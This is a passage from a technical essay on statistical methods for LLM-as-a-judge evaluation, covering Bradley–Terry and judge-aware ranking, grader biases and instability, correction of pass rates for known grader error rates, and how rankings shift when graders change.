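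No formula can recover the rank G would have given P, though. If G had ranked P above Q, P would have won with a mean rank of 1.33 against 1.67, but if G had ranked it below Q, Q would have won. Q came first in G's ranking without having to beat P, its main rival. Such an advantage averages out over many graders if outputs are missing at random, but not if, for example, the longest answers are missing because they exceeded a grader's input limit.

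Complete rankings have a related weakness. Suppose each item earns one point for every item ranked below it. If two graders rank X above Y above Z, and a third ranks Y above Z above X, then X and Y tie on four points. Adding a near-copy of Z, which every grader places just below Z, makes Y win by seven points to six, although every grader still ranks X and Y in the same order.

### The Bradley–Terry model

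The Bradley–Terry model works with pairs of outputs. The data can be verdicts from a grader that sees two outputs side by side, or the order of two scores from the same grader. The probability that output $i$ beats output $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is an output's strength in logits. This is the pass/fail Rasch model with a second output in place of the grader's severity. If a grader marks both outputs down by $\alpha$, the difference $(\theta_i - \alpha) - (\theta_j - \alpha)$ is still $\theta_i - \theta_j$, so severity drops out.

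If output X wins 75% of its comparisons with output Y, X is about 1.1 logits ahead. If Y is also 1.1 logits ahead of output Z, the model predicts that X beats Z 90% of the time, even if no grader has compared X with Z. Software fits the model the same way it fits a Rasch model.

In the table above, P and Q tie in the pairwise comparisons. Each beat the other once in their two comparisons, and neither lost to R or S.

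The judge-aware form of the model gives each grader $k$ its own discrimination $\gamma_k$, as the graded response model does:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)$$

A grader with a $\gamma_k$ near zero is close to tossing a coin.

Suppose that comparisons of many other outputs have given one grader a discrimination of 2 and another a discrimination of 0.5. The sharper grader prefers X to Y in 14 of 20 comparisons, and the blunter one prefers X in 45 of 100. Pooled, X has won 59 of 120, so the ordinary model puts Y ahead by 0.03 logits. The judge-aware model instead chooses the gap $d = \theta_X - \theta_Y$ that satisfies

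$$2\,\big(14 - 20\,\sigma(2d)\big) + 0.5\,\big(45 - 100\,\sigma(0.5d)\big) = 0$$

Each bracket is the number of wins for X minus the number expected under the model, and its weight is the discrimination in front of it. The solution is $d \approx 0.21$, which puts X ahead. Under the model, the less discriminating grader's slight preference for Y counts as noise.

### Do the extra parameters help?

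Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, tested this model on panels of LLM graders. One test used only eight graders, six they considered weak and two they considered strong. The estimated discriminations ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, with the two strong graders highest. Weighting the graders raised the rank correlation with the reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference ranking came from fitting the same judge-aware model to the full data, which gives that model an advantage.

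Comparing the models' rankings with human rankings is more informative. When ten LLM graders judged 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, the ordinary model's ranking already had a correlation of 0.970 with the human ranking, and the judge-aware model's had 0.996. The judge-aware model also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, with confidence intervals about 0.4 wide.

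Modelling discrimination may matter more for the intervals than for the ranking. In simulations where graders differed in discrimination, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of comparisons grew, because more data narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

A second 2026 study, *Who can we trust?* by Qian, Sun and colleagues, found a smaller benefit. The researchers had eight small open-weight models compare news summaries, 16 for each of 100 articles. They used each model's probability of preferring one summary to the other, averaged over both orders of presentation, rather than its bare verdict.

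| Method | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Average win probability, all eight graders | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal discrimination | 0.494 |
| Bradley–Terry, one discrimination per grader | 0.505 |
| Best single grader (Gemma 2 9B), Bradley–Terry | 0.504 |

Most of the improvement came simply from fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The full panel did hardly better than its best member, although nobody would have known which member that was without human scores. The estimated discriminations gave a useful hint, correlating at 0.72 with the graders' agreement with humans, but they mainly reflect how consistent a grader is. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, if most of a panel consistently favours long answers, the ranking will too.

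A single discrimination per grader also can't describe two competent graders who want different things. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term for this:

$$\log\frac{P_k(i \text{ beats } j)}{P_k(j \text{ beats } i)} = \gamma_k(\mu_i - \mu_j) + (d_{ki} - d_{kj})$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the panel's consensus about output $i$, and $d_{ki}$ is how far grader $k$ departs from it. The model assumes the departures follow a few shared patterns, such as a preference for polished prose, because it would otherwise have to estimate a separate ranking for every grader.

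In the paper's example, a coding expert and two generalists compare a correct but terse answer with a polished answer that has a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, and each generalist prefers it 15% of the time. When their judgments are pooled, the correct answer wins only 31% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The new model's output shows that the expert ranks the answers differently from the generalists. But its consensus ranking still puts the buggy answer first, because nothing in the comparisons identifies the expert as the one who is right.

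On three public datasets, the extra term raised accuracy at predicting unseen verdicts from 58% to 65%, 70% to 76% and 62% to 70%, compared with a simpler model that has one discrimination per grader. On a fourth, it made almost no difference (61% to 62%). Yu and colleagues also added a biased source that contributed about as many comparisons as all the real graders together. The new model's rankings then correlated with its original rankings at 0.17, 0.23, 0.62 and −0.33. The simpler model did worse on the first three datasets, but only one of the new model's four rankings still resembled the original.

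### No pass mark and no fixed zero

Ranks can't show whether any output is good enough, so they can't replace a cut score. If ten medical answers are all dangerous, one of them still ranks first. Ranks also don't change if every output improves equally.

Bradley–Terry strengths have the same two problems, although they look more like measurements. Adding 5 to every $\theta$ leaves every difference, and so every predicted probability, unchanged. Software usually sets the average strength to zero, so adding strong rivals to the pool lowers an output's number. The judge-aware model also has no fixed unit, because doubling every strength and halving every discrimination leaves its predictions unchanged. A strength of 1.5 in one pool therefore can't be compared with a strength of 1.5 in another.

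Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, restored a shared scale for search results. For each search query, an LLM grader first compares documents in groups of ten, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into strengths. The grader then answers five yes/no questions about each document. The easiest asks whether the topic is related to the query and the hardest whether the treatment is thorough. The probability that document $i$ passes question $c$ for query $q$ is

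$$\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_q\theta_i + a_q - \beta_c)\big)$$

Each question has a difficulty $\beta_c$ and discrimination $\gamma_c$ that are the same for all queries. The offset $a_q$ and multiplier $\tau_q$ are specific to each query and place its documents' strengths on the common scale. Because $\tau_q$ is positive, this rescaling doesn't change the order of documents within a query.

For example, the question "Does it explicitly and directly answer the query's primary question?" had a difficulty of 0.71 and a discrimination of 1.16 in one set of queries. Suppose the best document for each of two queries has a strength of 2, both multipliers are 1, and the offsets are 0 and −2. The first document then has an 82% chance of passing, while the second, which is the best of a poor set, has a 30% chance.

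To test the method, 46 annotators graded documents without seeing the grader's scores. The rank correlation between a query's average strength and its average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after. The questions given to annotators were deliberately written to resemble the rubric, which probably increased the agreement.

This method links scores across queries but not across graders, because Schmidt and colleagues fit the model separately for each grader and define zero as the average difficulty of the five questions for that grader. A grader that answers "no" more readily would therefore give the same documents lower calibrated scores. Differences in severity return because the yes/no questions reintroduce an absolute standard.

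Human raters face the same trade-off. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts compared images in pairs and also rated them from 1 to 5. They agreed more closely on the comparisons, but only the ratings could provide a common scale. The study therefore used the comparisons to order the images and fixed the scale with images whose ratings the experts agreed on.

### Faults of pairwise grading

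Asking a grader to compare two outputs removes the effect of its severity but introduces errors that single scores don't have. The best known is position bias. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four small models judge 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the same prompt changed no verdicts, but swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but requires twice as many comparisons.

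Verdicts can also change from one call to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of similarly good answers and had two older OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers each time, so this figure includes both position effects and random variation. A majority vote needed 11 calls, on average, to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time.

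The same graders also scored each answer separately, and the average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one grader and 0.36 for the other. A pairwise verdict doesn't show how strongly the grader preferred the winner.

Newer graders vary much more in stability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 4.9%, but the reversals averaged out over 500 prompts, and each top group contained the same models in all ten runs.

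Averaging over prompts did not make the graders agree. Gemini and the two Sonnet models ranked between 18% and 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although some of the candidates' answers had been cut short, which affected those figures. When the four graders gave single scores from 1 to 10 on another benchmark, their averages differed by up to about 2 points. Pairwise comparison avoids this difference in averages, but the graders still disagree about order.

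A grader may contradict itself by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No set of strengths can put every winner above the output it beat, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found such inconsistencies on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo, most often when the three systems were similarly good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Both graders are old, and current ones may do better.

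Irrelevant features of style also affect comparisons more than single scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had another model rewrite answers that a grader had rejected, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. With four open-weight graders, the rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the preferences implied by single scores.

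In a second experiment, the only criterion was whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them, so a tie was correct. Single scores were equal for 85% to 93% of these pairs, while pairwise graders declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt offered that option. However, a coarse scale also produces ties between outputs that differ in quality, as the 1–5 scores did in Girrbach and colleagues' study. Single scores may therefore be less affected by style partly because of their poor resolution, which would also hide small improvements that matter.

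### The choice of comparison output

Comparing every pair of $n$ systems takes $n(n-1)/2$ matches, or 231 for 22 systems. Many benchmarks save money by comparing each system with the same baseline system. This also gives the scores a fixed zero point, as long as the grader stays the same.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of that fixed system matters. Each of five graders compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the models 22 times for each grader, with a different model as the fixed system each time. The table gives four of the results for DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, measured by Kendall's tau.

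| Comparison model | Agreement with the ranking from all pairs | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

A fixed comparison output works much like a cut score, with a win as a pass. The worst comparison model was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, and weak models also worked badly. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. Changing the comparison model affected the ranking about as much as changing the grader.

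A benchmark also needs more prompts when its comparison model separates other models less often. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the comparison model differ, detecting that advantage reliably takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the comparison model, only 45% of prompts separate a typical pair of models, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as it has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a comparison model of middling strength, or comparing all pairs when there are only a few systems.

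Comparing all pairs also reduces the effect of contradictory verdicts. In the study of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions, comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, instead of comparing each model with one fixed model, raised the rank correlation with a human leaderboard from 0.950 to 0.964.

### Are ranks the only trustworthy part of a score?

Wang and Shah proved that scores can carry information beyond their order, even if a grader's scale could be any increasing function. They used the hardest possible case, in which two reviewers each score one of two items. Neither reviewer provides a ranking, so anyone who uses only ranks has to guess which item is better.

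They first showed that no fixed rule for choosing the better item from the two scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. For example, if one reviewer always gives 6 to 10 and the other always gives 1 to 4, choosing the item with the higher score always selects the generous reviewer's item. When items are assigned to reviewers at random, that item is the better one half the time.

Any other fixed rule must sometimes choose the item with the lower score, for example when one reviewer gives a 7 and the other a 4. Suppose both reviewers would give the better item a 7 and the worse item a 4. The rule then picks the worse item under at least one of the two possible assignments of items to reviewers, so it is right no more than half the time.

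The randomised rule described earlier, which favours the higher-scored item more strongly as the gap grows, does beat a coin toss. To see why, let $x$ be the quality of the better item, $y$ that of the worse one, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the reviewers' scales. Depending on the assignment, the better item leads by $f_1(x) - f_2(y)$ or by $f_2(x) - f_1(y)$, and either lead can be negative. Their sum is

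$$\big(f_1(x) - f_1(y)\big) + \big(f_2(x) - f_2(y)\big)$$

Both brackets are positive because each reviewer gives better items higher scores. So if the better item trails under one assignment, it leads by a larger margin under the other. In the earlier example with graders A and B, the leads were +5 and −1. A rule that gives larger gaps more weight therefore gains more from the correct lead than it loses from the misleading one.

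The proof needs each assignment to be equally likely, since otherwise the misleading one could occur most of the time. It also needs both reviewers to agree on which item is better and to have strictly increasing scales. LLM graders often don't meet the last two conditions because they weight criteria differently and give many ties. Wang and Shah extend the result to scores with random noise.

If each reviewer scores only one of the two items, the usual methods of comparing mean or median scores aren't guaranteed to beat a coin toss, however many reviewers there are. One method that is guaranteed to beat it is to pair the reviewers at random, apply the randomised rule to each pair and take a majority vote.

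Despite this guarantee, the randomised rule can be less accurate than choosing the higher score. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, it was right a little over 60% of the time when both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. When one reviewer was far too generous, the randomised rule was right about 55% of the time, and choosing the higher score was right 50% of the time.

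Teams can usually have the same LLM grader score both outputs instead. The rule would be most useful for comparing scores from separate studies, but nobody assigned the outputs in those studies to graders at random.

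## Correcting for known grading errors, and what cannot be recovered without human labels

A team often needs to know what share of a system's answers are acceptable, which a ranking can't show. A pass/fail grader gives this share directly, but its mistakes distort the figure. If the team knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true share from the reported one.

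### Correcting a pass rate

Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that are really good, $t$ the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of bad outputs that it passes. The observed pass rate is

$$p = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose 60% of the outputs are good. A lenient grader with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.30$ rates 69% of them good, and a severe one with $t = 0.70$ and $f = 0.05$ rates 44% good. The correction gives 0.39/0.65 = 60% for both.

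| True pass rate | Lenient grader reports | Severe grader reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 18% |
| 60% | 69% | 44% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 63.5% |

Adding a constant can't replace this correction, because the error changes with the share of outputs that are good. The severe grader's score is 2 points too low when 20% of the outputs are good and 26.5 points too low when 90% are. Both graders also understate improvements. Since $t - f = 0.65$, a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of only 6.5.

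### The cost of estimating the error rates

In practice, $t$ and $f$ come from outputs that both humans and the grader have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance is

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \pi^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

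where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the grader judged, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad outputs that humans labelled.

Suppose humans label 200 random outputs and find 120 good and 80 bad. The lenient grader passes 114 of the good ones and 24 of the bad ones, then passes 690 of another 1,000 outputs. Correcting for its errors puts the share of good outputs at 60%, give or take 8.4 points. Treating the grader as perfect would give 69%, give or take 2.9 points. That margin is narrower, but the estimate is too high. Even if the grader judged unlimited outputs, the margin on the corrected estimate would only fall to 7.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.8 points, so in this case the estimate is slightly more precise without the grader.

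Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a grader must be to be worth using. A grader that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction is inefficient because it uses the human labels only to estimate error rates, and ignores the direct estimate they provide of the share of good outputs. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels for both purposes. Chen and colleagues proved that it is more precise than the correction for large samples whenever the grader is imperfect. They also compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons (fewer than 50 per pair). The error-rate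 correction gave 90% intervals between 76 and 96 points wide, which are nearly useless for estimating a win rate. The most efficient methods gave intervals of 27 to 30 points.

Part of the problem was that $t - f$ was as low as 0.14 for some pairs. At that value, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a seven-point error in the corrected one. When $t = f$, the grader passes good and bad outputs equally often, so no formula can recover the true pass rate from its verdicts.

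The correction's one advantage is that it still works when the labelled outputs have a different share of good ones from the outputs being assessed. Suppose 80% of the labelled outputs are good, but only 60% of those being assessed. The lenient grader passes 82% of the labelled set, so it appears 2 points too generous. It passes 69% of the outputs being assessed, and subtracting 2 points gives 67%, while the error-rate correction still gives 60%. A team can therefore reuse old labels, or deliberately label more bad outputs if $f$ is the main source of uncertainty, provided that $t$ and $f$ are the same for both sets of outputs.

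### Testing a failure rate against a limit

Sometimes the question is only whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the rate at which an imperfect grader would flag failures.

For example, suppose a grader flags 80% of failures and 10% of acceptable outputs, and the limit on the failure rate is 10%. For a system exactly at the limit, the grader would flag 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of outputs. The test sets the passing threshold below 17% to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty in the grader's error rates, so that such a system has only about a 5% chance of passing.

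Here is what their formula gives with 10,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels, of which 20 are failures:

| Evidence | True failure rate at which a system has an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.5% |
| Grader that flags 80% of failures and 10% of acceptable outputs | 4.7% |
| Grader that flags 95% of failures and 2% of acceptable outputs | 8.0% |
| The 80%/10% grader, if its error rates were known exactly | 9.1% |

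Compared with using human labels alone, the weaker grader makes the test harder to pass and the better grader makes it easier. The last row shows the oracle gap, Feng and colleagues' term for the part of the loss that comes from estimating the error rates.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test kept wrong approvals near 5%. When the grader was accurate, it also approved more of the safe systems than a test using human labels alone. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but Feng and colleagues prefer explicit error rates because they help a team choose a grader.

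### Error rates that differ between systems

Using the same $t$ and $f$ for every system requires fewer human labels, but it can fail, as reusing a calibration map can. Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time, but the second's wrong answers are more convincing, so the lenient grader passes 40% of them instead of 30%. It passes 69% of the first system's answers and 73% of the second's. Correcting both with $f = 0.30$ gives 60% and 66%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 6.

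*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this. Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +0.3 |
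| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, $t - f$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently certain deficit. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

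The mathematics result is more worrying because a check would not have revealed the problem. The two values of $t - f$ were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave the wrong model a significant lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the error rates separately for each system. This requires human labels for each one, at least until the rates have proved stable, which removes much of the saving.

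### Ratings with several levels

For ratings with more than two levels, a confusion matrix replaces $t$ and $f$. Each column gives the distribution of a grader's scores for outputs at one true level. Suppose a grader scores answers as 1 (wrong), 2 (partly right) or 3 (right), and its only fault is to give a 1 to half of the partly right answers:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

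If $\boldsymbol\pi$ lists the true shares of the levels and $\boldsymbol\gamma$ the shares of the grader's scores, then

$$\boldsymbol\gamma = C\boldsymbol\pi, \qquad \boldsymbol\pi = C^{-1}\boldsymbol\gamma$$

Suppose this grader gives a system 45% 1s, 35% 2s and 20% 3s. The 2s are half of the partly right answers, so 70% of the answers are partly right. The grader gave the other 35% 1s, which leaves 10% that are wrong. This corrects the distribution, but it doesn't show which of the 1s should have been 2s.

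Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that overuses the middle of a six-level scale for conference papers. They estimated its confusion matrix from 200 labelled papers and used it to correct the scores of 1,000 papers. The table gives average counts over ten runs.

| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
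| Grader | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
| Corrected | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

The correction removes most of the central tendency on average, but single runs are much less reliable. The reported standard errors imply that the corrected number of weak rejects varied by about 37 papers from run to run, more than the 22-paper error the correction was meant to remove. A six-level matrix has 30 separate values to estimate, and a ten-level one has 90. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that a grader is rarely off by more than a level or two.

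### What a grader can reveal without labels

Many evaluations have no human labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked when a grader's scores alone can rank systems correctly. They represented graders and systems as points on a simplex, which is the set of all ways to divide 100% among a fixed number of scores. The simplex is a line segment for two scores and a triangle for three.

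We can plot the distribution of scores a system received, $\boldsymbol\gamma$, as a point in a simplex. Each column of the grader's confusion matrix $C$ is also a point, representing the distribution of scores the grader gives at one true level. A perfect grader's points are the corners of the simplex. Because $\boldsymbol\gamma = C\boldsymbol\pi$, each system's point is an average of the grader's points, weighted by the system's true share at each level, $\boldsymbol\pi$. Without labels, we can see the systems' points but not the grader's.

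Vossler and colleagues need to assume that the grader has the same confusion matrix for every system, which they call strong constancy. A weaker version allows a different matrix when a model grades itself. The grader must also do better than chance.

With two levels, every system's observed pass rate then lies between $f$ and $t$. We don't know either value, but as long as $t$ is greater than $f$, a higher observed pass rate means a higher true one. One grader is therefore enough to recover the ranking under strong constancy, and two graders and four systems are enough under the weaker version.

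Having the grader judge more outputs does not reveal the true pass rates. An observed rate of 69% could mean a true rate of 69% with a perfect grader, or 60% with the lenient grader.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of a dental hygiene coach, five graders looked for hallucinations in 200 responses from each of two small models. All five flagged the Qwen model more often than the Granite model, but the gap was 17.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.0 to 3.5 points for the other four, whose intervals included zero.

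If a grader's error rates were the same for both models, its errors could only shrink the gap between them, so the true gap would be at least as large as any observed gap. Sampling error aside, either the other four graders are very poor at detecting hallucinations, with $t - f$ no higher than 0.2, or GPT-6.1 Sol has different error rates on the two models. Without expert labels, the researchers could not tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol was catching real hallucinations or flagging too much.

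### Why three levels are harder

With three or more levels, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. The table compares the system from the confusion matrix example, here called Y, with another system, X. It gives the shares of 1s, 2s and 3s, with the mean in brackets.

| | Grader's scores | True levels if the grader is perfect | True levels if it gives 1 to half of the 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
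| System X | 50%, 10%, 40% | 50%, 10%, 40% (1.90) | 40%, 20%, 40% (2.00) |
| System Y | 45%, 35%, 20% | 45%, 35%, 20% (1.75) | 10%, 70%, 20% (2.10) |

Both explanations fit the grader's scores exactly, and in both the grader treats X and Y alike. But X is better under the first explanation and Y under the second. Having the grader score more answers wouldn't help, since the example already assumes we know the percentages exactly.

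This is because a 2 from the grader counts for more under the second explanation, where each visible 2 means that another partly right answer is hidden among the 1s. A two-level scale has no middle score whose value could change. Vossler and colleagues prove the same point with triangles. A system's true share of 1s equals the area of a small triangle divided by the area of the grader's triangle. They draw two possible grader triangles around the same two systems, and which system has the larger small triangle, and so the larger true share of 1s, depends on which grader triangle is used.

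The theorem rules out ranking some systems, but not all. If one system gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, their order would be the same under almost any plausible grader.

Adding more graders doesn't change the result if we know only each grader's overall distribution of scores. We can learn more from which outputs the graders agree on, and statisticians have long used patterns of agreement to estimate the error rates of human annotators. But the simplest methods assume that graders err independently given an output's true level. Vossler and colleagues consider that unlikely for language models, which train on similar data.

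Merging three levels into pass and fail doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If a grader passes 40% of near misses and 5% of hopeless answers, $f$, the rate at which it passes failing answers, will be higher for a system whose failures are mostly near misses. Because $f$ then differs between systems, the two-level guarantee no longer applies.

### Sensitivity tests on five benchmarks

Vossler and colleagues built a Bayesian model that relaxes the assumption that a grader behaves the same way across systems. One setting controls how much a grader's behaviour may vary between systems, and another controls how good graders are expected to be. A user raises or lowers one setting at a time and checks whether the ranking changes.

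They tried this on five benchmarks with reference scores that the model didn't see. GPQA and MMLU Pro have known answers, and people had rated the outputs in SummEval and MTBench. For Omni-MATH, an LLM grader produced the reference scores with the help of worked solutions. On GPQA, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini graded 19 models. The researchers chose these two graders because they were imperfect.

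The second column of the table gives the correlation between the ranking under perfect constancy and the ranking under the loosest setting. The last two columns show how often 95% intervals for a system's rank contained its true rank. The bootstrap intervals account only for the random choice of questions.

| Benchmark | Correlation after relaxing constancy | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian model |
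|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (two levels) | above 0.95 | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro (two levels) | 0.77 | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH (three levels) | 0.86 | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval (several levels) | above 0.95 | 73% | 92% |
| MTBench (several levels) | above 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

The number of levels did not predict which rankings were fragile. MMLU Pro has two levels and was the most sensitive, because the two-level guarantee depends on constancy. The systems on MTBench differed so clearly that their order did not change, while those on Omni-MATH were so close that small changes in the assumed grader reordered them.

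Changing the expected quality of the graders made little difference, with correlations above 0.99 throughout. This offers limited reassurance, because every version of the model assumes that graders tend to give scores close to the true level.

The model's main benefit is more realistic uncertainty estimates. On four benchmarks, its intervals were wider than the bootstrap's and contained the true rank more often, although their coverage was still well below 95% on Omni-MATH. Its rankings were only slightly more accurate overall, and on GPQA a plain average of the graders' scores correlated slightly better with the true ranking (0.922, against 0.916 for the model).

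### A harm rate that depended on the grader

Safety benchmarks often report the share of a model's responses that a grader labels harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much this figure depends on the grader. Six models each gave one response to each of the 400 test cases in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses using twelve prompts that all contained the same definition of harm.

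| Model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of this variation came from rewording alone. Among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of instructions, DeepSeek's rate still varied by up to 20.1 points. Copyright cases, a quarter of the benchmark, accounted for most of the variation. Their harm rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. The choice of prompt therefore mainly affected what counted as a harmful response to a copyright request.

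The ranking was steadier, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between prompts. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Sonnet often swapped places. If the grader's error rates were the same for every model, changing the prompt could reverse the order of two models only through sampling error, so the error rates probably differed between GLM-5 and Sonnet.

Zhang also used other models as graders, and Sonnet called more responses harmful than either MiniMax M2 or GLM-5 on matching prompts. Averaging Zhang's results for Sonnet over the prompts that GLM-5 graded gives a harm rate of about 17.0%, compared with 14.2% for GLM-5. Over the prompts that MiniMax graded, Sonnet's rate was about 11.6%, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax. Sonnet's overall average was only 7.9%, which makes GLM-5 look much stricter than it was, because each grader had different prompts. There were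 no human labels, so we can't tell which grader's rate is closest to the truth.

Human labels can settle such a dispute only if people agree on what they are labelling. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of deciding whether a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. The share of the same 10,276 cases judged not to acknowledge the hint was 25.6% with a list of text patterns, 17.4% when three LLM graders also checked the cases the patterns missed, and 30.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the second method and seventh under the third.

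The text patterns counted any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to classify whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Someone would have to choose between those definitions before using human labels to estimate $t$ and $f$.

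## What happens when a grader is updated or replaced

Every correction described so far relies on measurements of a particular grader, such as its severity, its calibration map or its error rates. Those measurements no longer apply when the grader changes. Providers release new versions every few months, retire old ones, and sometimes change a model without changing its name. If scores fall after such a change, the cause could be worse outputs or a harsher grader.

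Suppose the old version of a grader scored a system's January outputs, $X_1$, and the new version scored its June outputs, $X_2$. The change in the average score has two parts:

$$\bar s_{\text{new}}(X_2) - \bar s_{\text{old}}(X_1) = \big[\bar s_{\text{old}}(X_2) - \bar s_{\text{old}}(X_1)\big] + \big[\bar s_{\text{new}}(X_2) - \bar s_{\text{old}}(X_2)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in the system, as the old grader would have measured it. The second is the effect of switching graders. A chart of average scores shows only the total, and separating the two effects requires both graders to have scored some of the same outputs.

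### Five version changes on the same essays

Sunkavalli's twelve graders all scored the same Portuguese essays and included five pairs of older and newer models. A positive shift means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of grader | Shift in average score (of 1000) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
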